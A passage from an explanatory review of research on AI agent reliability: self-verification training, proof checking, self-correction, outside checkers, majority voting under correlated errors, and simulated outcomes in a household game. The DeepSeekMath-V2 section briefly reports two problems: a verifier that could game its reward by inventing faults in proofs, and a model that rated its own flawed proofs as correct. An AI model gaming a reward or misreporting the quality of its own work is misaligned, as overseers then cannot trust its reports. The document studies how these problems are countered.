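| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% | 3,273 → 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% | 4,458 → 1,152 |

Models trained only to judge answers solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them, and wrote much less. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models trained to judge had learned to check only when they noticed a likely mistake. To test this, the researchers had another model insert errors into partial solutions to 1,545 problems and asked the trained models to continue. The model trained to judge recovered more often than the one trained to solve. Training a model to judge answers might therefore make a single line of reasoning less vulnerable to an early mistake, without branching.

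Training to judge also made the models' judgements more accurate, although its advantage over training to solve shrank as the models grew. When the smallest model judged solutions written by a different model, its accuracy was 45.6% before training, 46.0% after training to solve and 62.3% after training to judge. For the largest model, the figures were 64.5%, 68.8% and 69.5%.

The researchers also had the smallest model check the candidates in a majority vote, and its checks became slightly helpful only after it was trained to judge. Before training, they made almost no difference on three benchmarks and lowered the score by 3.6 points on a fourth. After training, they raised the score by 1.2 points on one benchmark and 1.4 on another, made no difference on a third, and led to one more problem solved on the last, a competition with 30 problems.

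### Checking proofs

A mathematical proof has no final number that a program can compare with a reference, so a model needs another way to learn what counts as correct. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians score proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound with minor gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed), then trained a verifier to predict these scores. The verifier could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof a low score while inventing the faults, so they trained a second checker, called a meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported faults were real.

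Before any training in self-assessment, the model that wrote the proofs tended to call its own work correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in it. The researchers then required this model to follow each proof with a critique and a score of its own. Leaving aside a condition on formatting, the reward was:

0.76 × P + 0.24 × (1 − |S − P|) × Q

Here P is the verifier's score for the proof, S is the model's own score for it, and Q is the meta-verifier's score for the model's critique. If the proof is fatally flawed (P = 0), a model that scores it 0 and critiques it accurately gets a reward of 0.24, while a model that gives itself a perfect score gets nothing. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment gets 1, so the model gains something by recognizing a failure but far more by solving the problem.

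At its most intensive setting, the trained model started with 64 proofs of each problem, checked each one 64 times, and used the criticisms to write new proofs for up to 16 rounds. Human experts graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. A single model wrote and checked the proofs, with no outside check during the search. Its proofs of the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and it usually identified the real flaws in its proofs of the others. An agent could use these checks to decide when to ask for help.

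The final scores don't show how much of this success came from checking, since the search also generated a very large number of proofs. A smaller experiment on 31 shortlisted Olympiad problems tests this more directly. The model revised its proof until it gave it a perfect score or had made eight attempts, and the average quality of the final proofs rose with the number of attempts allowed. The proofs it rated highest were also much better than average. But the trained verifier graded these proofs, so the result partly reflects agreement between two checkers with the same training.

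### What the training depends on

All of this training needs answers whose correctness is already known. Chen and colleagues used reference solutions, and Shao and colleagues used expert scores. The proof system depended less on people in the last two rounds of training. The verifier examined each new proof many times, the meta-verifier confirmed or rejected the faults it reported, and the software derived a score from the result. These scores agreed well with expert judgement in spot checks. The method applies the same asymmetry to the verifier's reports, since confirming a reported fault is easier than finding it. It still started from human scores, in a field where experts largely agree on what a valid proof is.

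Defenders of self-checking don't claim that these results carry over to every kind of decision. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the benefits extend to larger models or to tasks such as planning. Weng and colleagues note that their method can succeed only if one of the candidates is right. Even MiroMind, whose agent is built around verification, calls it "a fragile assumption" that a model's own reasoning can guarantee the quality of each step.

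The Lisbon flight shows why labels for open-ended decisions are hard to get. If the agent keeps a booking with a 65% chance of success and the traveller makes her connection, that doesn't show the decision was right, because the agent may have taken a risk she would have refused. An airline could grade the agent's judgements against thousands of recorded connections, but it still wouldn't know whether passengers who switched to a later flight would have made their original one.

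## The case that only outside evidence makes an agent more reliable

Training can make a model better at judging its own work, but it can't give the model information about anything that happened after training ended. According to the third view, the same limit applies to every procedure that adds no new observation or test.

### The argument from missing information

Suppose the flight to Chicago leaves from a nearby gate on half of all days and from a distant one on the rest, and the agent hasn't looked up today's gate. Even if it samples ten lines of reasoning and all ten assume the nearby gate, the answer will be right only half the time, because none of the reasoning uses information about today's gate, which the agent could get with one lookup.

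Information theory has a general form of this argument, the data processing inequality. Let X be the unknown fact, C everything the agent has to work with (its model, the prompt and past tool results) and Y whatever it writes. If Y depends only on C and on random draws unrelated to X, then

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; C)

where I is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) applies the inequality to models that generate their own training data. Each round can preserve or lose information about the target skill, but it can't add any. This holds for every such training method until outside data or a check against the truth enters the loop. Han and colleagues propose a matching design rule, that at least one stage of every loop should use a signal the model did not generate.

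The strongest reply is that the inequality holds but ignores the work of extracting information. The number 391 determines its prime factors, 17 and 23, so in this sense anyone who has read "391" already has all the information about them, but most people would still have to calculate them. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) states formally that more computation can improve access to information without exceeding what the inputs contain. Mathematical proof is the extreme case, since a theorem follows from the axioms even if nobody has found the proof.

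### Missing facts and unused knowledge

The inequality therefore rules out a gain only where the model lacks the relevant fact, such as today's boarding gate. Information about the need to clear passport control in Frankfurt is already in the model, so a plan that ignores this step leaves that information unused.

All three views imply that when a fact is missing, extra thinking won't make the agent better at guessing the gate, although it may help the agent notice that it needs a lookup. The views differ about cases where the model has the knowledge but hasn't used it. Defenders of branching and self-checking must predict that more thinking helps in these cases, even with nothing new in the prompt. A strict supporter of outside evidence must predict no gain. A more moderate one can predict some gain but expect it to be unreliable, because the model often fails to detect when its answer is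 right.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how much knowledge models have but fail to use. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it without the passage. Two of the questions reversed the fact, for example by asking which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis) instead of where Oasis first played.

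The strongest models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall a quarter to a third when they answered without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that these and similar models had missed, compared with at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. It also made their answers more consistent, so the gain didn't come from more varied guessing. When the models could choose from a list, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, which supports the claim that recognising an answer is easier than producing it.

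This result refutes the strict version of the third view. But it is weak evidence of how often agents fail because they don't use what they know, since Calderon and colleagues chose facts that don't change over time, unlike gates, queues and seat counts, which change by the hour. Chen and Chen test the distinction on an agent's actions. In a household game, they found that true observations improved single decisions, while the model's own simulations did not.

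### Self-correction with and without the right answer

The best-known evidence for the third view comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered a question, reviewed the answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. Other researchers had reported large gains from this procedure, but they had stopped asking for revisions once the model's answer matched the correct one. Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without this stopping rule.

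| Model | Benchmark | First answer | Software stops when the answer is right | Model decides for itself (two rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K (word problems) | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA (combining facts) | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
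| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

With the stopping rule, revision can't lower accuracy, because the model never revises a correct answer. Even the 13.9-point gain on CommonSenseQA is less impressive than it looks. Its questions have five options, so a program that replaced each wrong answer with a random untried option would have reached about 88% in two rounds.

Without the rule, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three-quarters of the word problems. When it switched, it more often went from right to wrong than the reverse. The prompt told the model to find problems with its answer, which probably caused part of the drop in accuracy. Huang and colleagues also tried three more neutral prompts on GPT-4-Turbo, whose first answers to the word problems were 91.5% correct. After two rounds, accuracy was 90% or 91%, depending on the prompt, a loss of at most three questions out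 of 200. Self-correction therefore didn't help the stronger models, but it didn't necessarily do much harm either.

The researchers also tested debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read and criticise each other's answers. On GSM8K, a single answer was right 76.7% of the time. When each method used nine answers in total, debate reached 83.0% and a plain majority vote reached 88.2%. This counts against debate, but it also complicates the view that only outside evidence makes an agent more reliable, because a majority vote uses none and still raised accuracy by 11.5 points over a single answer.

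Those models are long out of date, and at least one newer model, DeepSeekMath-V2, has learned through training to find real flaws in its own proofs. But just asking a model to review its answer still seems to achieve little. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) asked five models from 2024 and early 2025 to review their answers to 709 multiple-choice mathematics questions. Accuracy changed by between −1.4 and +0.5 percentage points. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, went from 94.8% to 95.3%. When the models estimated the star ratings of film reviews, reviewing their estimates increased the error of all five. Tao and colleagues report the same pattern for two GPT-5 models.

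They attribute the failure to a lack of outside information, but their human control group improved without any. Like the models, these people saw only the question and their earlier answer, yet they went from 83.0% to 88.0% on the mathematics questions and reduced their error on the film ratings by 18%. A mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, so a second reading can help a solver who uses it well. The models failed on the mathematics questions because they didn't use information they had.

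### A model proposes and a program checks

If a model can't tell which of its answers are right, a developer can use something else to check them. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposed a design in which the model suggests a complete plan and a set of critics checks it. Hard critics are programs that test correctness, such as whether each action is possible at that point or whether the plan stays within budget. Soft critics assess style and preference, and can be language models. A controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again until the plan passes every hard critic.

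The guarantee holds because the hard critics are sound, meaning they never accept an incorrect plan. In the earlier example, the model was right in 10% of attempts and the check passed one wrong answer in ten, so only about half the accepted answers were right. With a sound check, every accepted answer is right, but the model may never propose a right answer. If the check also never rejects a right answer and the attempts are independent, at least one of 15 attempts succeeds 79% of the time. For a model that is right once in a thousand attempts, the figure is 1.5%.

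GPT-4 alone solved about a third of a set of Blocksworld problems. With a program that checked each plan and reported the errors, it solved 82% within 15 rounds. When the names of the objects and actions were disguised, GPT-4 rarely produced a plausible plan, and the same checker raised its success rate to only about 10%. On a travel-planning benchmark, GPT-3.5 achieved 0.7% with the best prompting methods. Automated critics raised that rate about sixfold, but most plans still failed.

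Kambhampati and colleagues also report an experiment on colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points match. GPT-4 did worse when it criticised its own solutions than when it gave its first one, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and moved on to wrong ones. The paper's general claim that language models can't plan is based on models from that period, but the reason for separating the proposer from the checker doesn't depend on that claim.

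An imperfect check can still be useful. In *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2024) trained two small models to revise wrong answers, then varied only the verifier that decided which answers needed revision. They compared a copy of the small model trained as a verifier, GPT-4, and a verifier that used the true answers. On commonsense questions, Gemma, a 7-billion-parameter model, got 32.8% of its first answers wrong. Its own verifier flagged 0.6% of answers for revision, and GPT-4 flagged 38.6%. The researchers had set the small verifier's threshold to maximise accuracy on a separate set of questions, so its judgements were apparently so poor that ignoring nearly all of them worked best.

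With GPT-4 as the verifier, Gemma's accuracy rose by an average of 8.3 points across five benchmarks. With the small verifiers, the gains were minor at best, and more training in revision didn't increase them for Llama 2, the other model tested. GPT-4's verdicts included no new observations of the world, but they reflected some of the extra ability of a much stronger model.

Good feedback doesn't guarantee a good revision, either. *Feedback Friction* (2025) gave models three kinds of feedback on wrong answers: a statement that the answer was wrong, a critique by the same model with access to the correct answer, and a critique by a stronger model with the same access. The models struggled to make full use of the feedback, none of which revealed the correct answer.

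### Formal proof

The clearest success from combining many attempts with an outside check is in mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checkers had accepted it.

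Lean has a small core program, the kernel, that must approve every proof. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that the Lean community also recommends running proofs through checkers written by other people, because a bug in one checker is unlikely to be in another. Two of the checkers used for the Riemann proof come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

The result supports both sides of the argument about information. Lean uses no observations of the world, and computation brought out a theorem that already followed from the axioms. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites an account of months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance. But mathematicians could trust the result within a day only because the verdict didn't depend on Claude. "Outside evidence" therefore includes both observations, which can supply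 missing facts, and sound checkers, which can reliably test reasoning from facts the agent already has.

### Why most decisions have no such checker

A checker needs an exact statement of what counts as correct. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the formal statement, and the community confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. In programming, tests can define what counts as correct. Huang and colleagues call running the code a perfect verifier when the tests fully specify what the program should do, but many requests to a programming agent come with few or no tests.

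Someone also has to build the checker. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that language models can draft the rules for human experts to correct, once per domain. A plan that passes is correct according to those rules, which may be wrong or incomplete. For the Lisbon flight, a program could confirm that the evening flight has seats and that 55 minutes exceeds the official minimum connection time in Frankfurt. It could not confirm that the traveller will reach the gate, since that depends on a queue that hasn't formed yet. The real outcome would settle that, but only after the agent has kept or given up the booking.

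Most decisions can only be partially checked. Kambhampati and colleagues compare these partial checks to mission planning at NASA, where each specialist can at best certify having no objection. An agent can also gather available observations, such as the current gate, the latest delay and the length of the queue. If it does not know whether the traveller prefers a risky connection or a late arrival, it can ask her.

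## Do parallel branches make different mistakes?

Majority voting needs no outside evidence, but it helps much less when the branches tend to make the same mistake.

### What a vote can do

Suppose the agent handling the Lisbon flight has to answer a yes-or-no question, and each branch is right with probability p, independently of the others. With five branches, the majority is right if three, four or five of them are right, which has the probability

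10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or four branches are right. For p = 0.7, the three terms are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, so the vote is right 83.7% of the time. For p = 0.4, it is right 31.7% of the time, which is worse than the 40% for a single branch. As the number of branches grows, the vote's accuracy approaches 100% for p = 0.7 and 0% for p = 0.4.

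When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win without a majority, as long as it gets more votes than any single wrong one. If 40% of branches are right and the rest are spread evenly over six wrong answers, a large vote almost always picks the right answer. But a large enough vote almost always picks the wrong answer if 45% of branches agree on it, even though 40% are still right.

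### Why adding branches stops helping

Branches usually share causes of error. In the Lisbon example, they all come from the same model and read the same prompt and the same delay report, which may be out of date. Suppose that half the time, a shared cause leads all five branches to the same answer, which is right 70% of the time. In the other half, the branches are independent and their majority vote is right 83.7% of the time. Overall, the vote is right in 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 83.7% = 76.8% of cases. Adding branches improves only the independent half, so accuracy can't exceed 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 100% = 85%.

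The general formula uses the correlation r between two branches, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. In the example, r is 0.5. Score each branch 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Across questions, the variance of the average score of N branches is

p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)r) / N

Each of the N branches contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of the total score, and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of branches contributes a covariance of r × p(1 − p). Dividing the sum by N² gives the formula. As N grows, the contribution of the individual variances shrinks towards zero, but there are almost N² pairs, so the variance of the average levels off at p(1 − p)r, which comes from the errors that branches share.

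N branches whose errors have a pairwise correlation of r reduce variance only as much as N / (1 + (N − 1)r) independent branches would, a number that never exceeds 1/r. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

Anchan and Sen (2026) point out in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* that correlation alone doesn't determine how accurate a large vote can become. The limit depends on how many questions the branches usually get wrong. Suppose each branch is right 85% of the time on half of all yes-or-no questions and 55% of the time on the other half. A large enough vote gets every question right. Now suppose each branch is right 75% of the time on nine-tenths of the questions and 25% on the rest. A large vote then gets a tenth of the questions wrong, even though average accuracy is 70% and the correlation is about 0.11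 in both cases.

### More branches or longer thinking?

An agent that can run five branches could instead use the same computation for one longer line of reasoning. Anchan and Sen compare the two in a mathematical model. Longer reasoning reduces the error rate only to a floor, because some mistakes persist however long the reasoning continues. Voting across branches also has a floor, because the branches share some mistakes. With enough computation, the method with the lower floor has the lower error rate.

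In the worked example, a single line of reasoning with budget b has an error rate of 0.08 + 0.22e^(−b), which is 16.1% at b = 1 and approaches 8% as the budget grows. As in the earlier example, all branches copy a single draw with probability r, so voting among branches with b = 1 can't reduce the error rate below r × 16.1%. This limit equals the single line's 8% limit when r = 0.08/0.161 = 0.497. With a total budget of five, one long line is wrong 8.1% of the time. A vote among five lines with b = 1 is wrong 5.8% of the time when r = 0.2, but 9.7% when r = 0.5.

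These numbers are illustrative, but developers could measure how often their own agents are wrong and how correlated those errors are. For branches that are wrong 5.5% of the time with a correlation of 0.12, the model gives a voting floor of 0.7% if shared mistakes work as in the example, and at most 3.1% if they follow another pattern. Voting would then be the better use of a large budget whenever longer thinking leaves more than 3.1% of answers wrong.

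### Independence in theory and in practice

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) predicts very low error rates by assuming that errors are independent. Its system breaks a business process into small steps, has several models answer each one, groups answers with the same meaning and accepts the answer from the largest group. If each answer is wrong 5% of the time and errors are independent, a vote among five answers is wrong about 0.12% of the time, and a vote among 13 meets the "Six Sigma" manufacturing standard of at most 3.4 errors per million.

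The same paper reports error correlations of 0.42 between runs of one model, 0.18 with a temperature of 0.7, and 0.08 between models from different families. Its upper bound for correlated errors includes the correlation multiplied by the error rate of a single answer. With the lowest correlation and a 5% error rate, this term alone is 4,000 errors per million. Patel and colleagues conclude that their design could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, but their bound guarantees the standard for 13 votes only if the correlation is below about 0.00005. They also report 3.4 errors per million in three business applications, though confirming that rate would take hundreds of thousands of actions with known answers.

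Recent models repeat many of their mistakes. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 financial questions, mostly from professional exams, along with variants such as paraphrases, translations and reordered options. The models got 8.7% of cases wrong. In 60% of these errors, the answers scored at least 0.8 out of 1 for consistency across the variants, and in more than three-quarters of those, the wrong answer was identical every time. On the questions both models answered, they shared 159 of these consistent errors, compared with about 45 expected if their errors were independent.

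A more accurate model can also be more consistent in its mistakes. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), Qwen3-8B was the most accurate of three small models on one set of questions about financial reports. It gave the same answer in all eight samples for 82% of the questions, and nearly a quarter of those unanimous answers were wrong. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), models voted on behalf of individual people. Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of those people, so using five runs instead of one didn't measurably reduce errors for the group it represented worst.

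### When a vote makes things worse

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) had two small models answer 198 graduate-level science questions, each with four options, 64 times. Voting among the 64 answers had lower expected accuracy than a single answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy across all the questions still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

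Both results can hold because a large vote pushes the accuracy on each question towards 0% or 100%. If 20% of answers are right and 60% pick the same wrong option, the vote is almost always wrong, and accuracy falls by nearly 20 points. If half the answers are right and no wrong option gets more than a quarter, accuracy rises by nearly 50 points. The models faced many questions of the first kind, where accuracy was already low and could not fall much, and fewer of the second.

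Bahuguna found the pattern in 47 of the questions and then preregistered a test on the other 151, fixing the hypotheses and pass marks before analysing the results. Bahuguna predicted that voting would lower accuracy on at least a third of these questions for both models. It did so on 60.3% of them for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama. Qwen's average accuracy on the 151 questions didn't rise.

An agent could avoid the losses if it could tell when not to vote. With the best number of samples for each question, Qwen would have reached 48.6%, though this figure is somewhat inflated because the same samples determined both the choice and the score. Bahuguna looked for a signal that would identify these questions without the answer key, and tried three:

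- Agreement: if at least six of the first eight samples agreed, the system accepted their answer, and otherwise it held the full vote. This saved about a third of the samples but didn't improve accuracy. Even when at least three-quarters of all samples agreed, Qwen's most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time and Llama's only 28.6%.
- Average uncertainty over all tokens: this mostly reflected the wording of the reasoning, since the answer was only one of about 600 tokens.
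- The probability of the answer letter: in a typical sample that disagreed with the most common answer, the chosen letter was still more than 700 million times as probable as the next one. Within a question, right answers didn't have a detectably larger lead than wrong ones.

Both models are small, neither was trained to reason at length, and Llama was barely better than guessing, so the rates probably don't apply to current agents. Results on the financial questions suggest that stronger models have the same problem, but on a much smaller share of questions.

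In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain how samples can agree on a wrong answer without influencing one another. They ran five open-weight models four times on each question, with 32 samples per run. They used three of the runs to estimate how often each model gave each answer, then simulated independent draws at those rates. On science and competition mathematics questions, the simulation reproduced nearly all the agreement in runs where the most common answer was wrong.

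The samples therefore behaved like independent draws from the same biased distribution. If the model favours one wrong answer to a question, more sampling only makes that answer more certain to be chosen. Simulations based on older GPT-4.1 data explained less of the agreement, 81–93% on the science questions and 59–78% on the mathematics. The 53 people who produced that data wrote their own prompts, which may explain the difference.

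### Trying to make the branches differ

Giving branches different instructions, to keep them from favoring the same wrong answer, made no clear difference in *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026). Nitarach tested the open model gpt-oss-120b on 50 olympiad-level problems, using votes among eight attempts. With identical instructions, the system solved 39.3 problems on average over 21 runs. With three mixtures of strategies, such as trying small cases first or working backwards, it solved 40, 40 and 38, which is within the normal variation between runs. A smaller model with the original instructions solved 31, so the choice of model mattered far more.

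Nitarach concludes that high-temperature sampling had already made the errors independent, because every estimate of their correlation was negative. But the formula behind these estimates gives −1/(N − 1) whenever some of a problem's N attempts are right and others are wrong, so the estimates are not evidence of independence. The alternative strategies may have been too weak to help, since most did worse than the original instructions when used alone.

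Mixing models doesn't guarantee different mistakes either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The vote probably did worse partly because it gave weak and strong models equal weight. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) reports that three models' daily stock forecasts had an error correlation of 0.96, making them equivalent to 1.03 independent voters.

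At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions, and gpt-oss-120b solved about 45 of the 50 olympiad problems at least once in 20 attempts. Branching thus often produces a right answer that loses the vote, so the agent needs another way to identify it.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, find the step where lines of reasoning diverge and have a trained model judge which continuation is better supported. They tested this with small models. On grade-school word problems where the majority was wrong but at least one branch was right, the method recovered the right answer in 65% of cases; majority voting gets all of these wrong by definition. The average gain over voting across four benchmarks was only about three points. A model that judged the answers without this training or a focus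 on the point of divergence did no better than voting overall.

### Disagreement as a warning

An agent can also use its branches to decide whether to answer. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran agents based on four models ten times each on 200 questions that require combining facts from several documents. The agents could search for documents, read them and submit an answer. The table compares a single run, a vote among three runs, and a rule under which the agent answers only if all three agree.

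| Model | Single run | Vote among three | Accuracy when all three agree | Questions answered under this rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting raised accuracy by at most two points. Answering only when the runs agreed raised accuracy on the answered questions by 6 to 14 points for three of the models, but left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered. Under this rule, GPT-5 would give about 13 wrong answers on the 200 questions instead of 41, and leave about 90 questions for a person.

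Mehta attributes the small gains from voting to early wrong actions, which steer the rest of a run. If a model strongly favours a bad first search, most of its runs will start with that search, read the same unhelpful documents and reach the same wrong answer. On the Lisbon flight, every run might start with the delay report and never look up the passport control queue, so ten votes for keeping the booking would be little more reliable than one.

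Differences between the models fit this explanation. Llama's runs diverged by the second step on about half of the questions, compared with only 4–6% for Claude and GPT-5. When Claude's majority answer was wrong, the ten runs had followed at most two different sequences of actions 61% of the time, compared with 25% for Llama. Llama also gained the most from a vote among ten runs, 4.4 points, compared with 2.0 for Claude. With only four models, this evidence is suggestive at best, and Mehta didn't test whether changing the first search would change the final answers.

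Disagreement between runs can be a useful warning even when voting barely helps. A vote succeeds only if the right answer is the most common one, but disagreement is useful as a warning as long as errors are more frequent where the runs disagree. If three runs give three different answers to a question with one right answer, at least two must be wrong, while three matching answers may all be right or all wrong.

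Some of the benefit comes from skipping hard questions. After Mehta accounted for difficulty, the link between consistent actions and accuracy remained for three models but disappeared for Claude. The effect of difficulty matters little if an agent only has to decide when to ask for help. Agreement among runs also predicted failure better than the models' own confidence ratings. Agreement scored 0.65 to 0.74 for the three models in this comparison, and the ratings scored 0.48 to 0.55, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

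Gemini's actions were more informative than its answers. It was right on 86.5% of questions when its ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, and on 41.2% when they followed four or more. An agent that compares only final answers would miss this sign that it may be wrong.

Disagreement between branches can be a useful warning, but it doesn't reveal errors that all branches share. In the financial tests, accepting only answers with a consistency score of at least 0.8 would have kept 90% of the answers and reduced the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but the accepted answers would still have included 60% of all the errors. Nearly all of these errors remained even when Zhang, Gondara and Novikova required perfect consistency.

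## Does a simulated outcome tell the agent anything new?

Branches from one model often share its mistakes. Simulating an action can correct such a mistake only if the prediction contains information the model wasn't already using to judge the action. Chen and Chen tested this by comparing simulations with placebos.

### A planner in which only the notes change

The experiments use ALFWorld, a text-based household game with tasks such as putting a clean mug in a coffee machine. In Chen and Chen's planner, a model rates each candidate action from 1 to 9 after reading a note about it. The researchers kept this planner fixed and replaced only the notes.

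They first graded 1,590 single decisions from 267 games. Each decision offers four candidate actions, one of which is impossible at that point, such as taking a mug from a shelf the agent has already left. Formal rules define what every action does, so a planning program called Fast Downward could calculate the fewest steps needed to finish the task after each one. A choice counts as correct if no other candidate lets the agent finish in fewer steps. A random choice is right about 26% of the time.

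Without notes, Llama-3.1-8B was right in 67.7% of decisions, while Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B were each right in 85.3%. The table shows the change in percentage points with each kind of note.

| Note | Content | Llama-8B | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic text | a neutral sentence as long as the simulation | −1.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Intent | the purpose of the action, with no predicted result | +1.9 | +1.0 | +1.8 |
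| Self-simulation | the model's own prediction of the result | −1.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Shuffled simulation | the model's prediction for a different candidate | −5.2 | −7.1 | −8.2 |
| True observation | the game's real response | +11.0 | +8.4 | +8.1 |
| True observation, objects hidden | the real response without newly visible objects | +7.2 | +2.6 | +2.5 |
| Shuffled true observation | the real response to a different candidate | −11.5 | −10.8 | −11.1 |
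| Flipped outcome | success reported as failure, and failure as success | −9.7 | −7.5 | −9.8 |

Notes about the wrong action or with the wrong result led to worse choices, which shows that the notes influenced the ratings. True observations led to much better choices. The models' own simulations made no measurable difference.

In one example, Llama-8B had to examine a CD under a lamp. The agent was at a garbage can and had just seen the CD there. Without notes, the model gave its highest rating, 7.34, to picking up the CD, which was correct. It gave 6.82 to going to the garbage can, which was useless because the agent was already there. The model's simulation of that move described arriving and finding the CD. With this simulation as the note, the move's rating rose to 7.47 and the agent chose it. When the note was instead the game's real response, "Nothing happens," the rating fell to 5.04.

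### Why the simulations added so little

The most important part of a simulation was its prediction of whether an action would work at all. Llama-8B's simulations described 86% of the impossible actions as successful. The larger models' simulations made this mistake for only about a quarter of them, but still didn't improve the models' choices because they mostly repeated what the ratings already reflected. Even without notes, Qwen-27B chose an impossible action in only 3.7% of decisions and Gemma-31B in 2.6%. Simulations predicted the failure more than 80% of the time when the model had already rated the impossible action lowest, but only 62% of the time in the other decisions, where a warning could have helped more.

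Chen and Chen then used the game's real response to correct this one error in the simulations. Accuracy rose by 5.2 points for Llama-8B and by just over two points for each larger model. Asking the models to check for themselves whether an action was possible helped much less. It made the simulations more accurate about impossible actions, but only Qwen-27B made better choices, with a gain of 1.3 points.

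Simulations from a stronger model did help a weaker one. Qwen-27B's notes raised Llama-8B's accuracy by 5.0 points and reduced the share of impossible actions among its choices from 20.7% to 12.5%. The same notes didn't help Gemma-31B, which was already good at judging which actions were possible. Llama-8B's notes lowered the accuracy of both larger models, by 3.3 and 2.5 points. A simulation's value therefore depends on its accuracy and on what the model reading it can't already do well.

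Some facts were missing from all three models. In 572 of the decisions, the best action was to visit or open a place the agent hadn't seen yet. True observations raised accuracy on these decisions by 18 to 21 points, while self-simulation changed it by between −3.0 and +2.1 points. A model may have learned that watches are often in drawers, but it can't predict which drawer holds a particular watch.

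### Why simulation can still help over a whole game

Chen and Chen also had the two larger models play 134 full games of up to 40 steps. The agent proposed its own candidate actions, usually several per step. The table shows the share of games won.

| Procedure | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Acting directly, without ratings | 74.6% | 77.6% |
| Ratings without notes | 81.3% | 70.9% |
| Ratings with intent notes | 86.6% | 73.9% |
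| Ratings with recalled observations | 87.3% | 72.4% |
| Ratings with shuffled simulations | 76.1% | – |
| Ratings with self-simulations | 90.3% | 76.9% |
| Ratings with true observations | 88.8% | 77.6% |

Here self-simulation helped Qwen-27B about as much as true observations did, with a 1.5-point difference that amounts to only two games. A recalled observation is a note of what the agent last saw at the place where the action leads, or a note that the agent hasn't been there. These notes involve no prediction, but they alone produced two-thirds of the gain from self-simulation.

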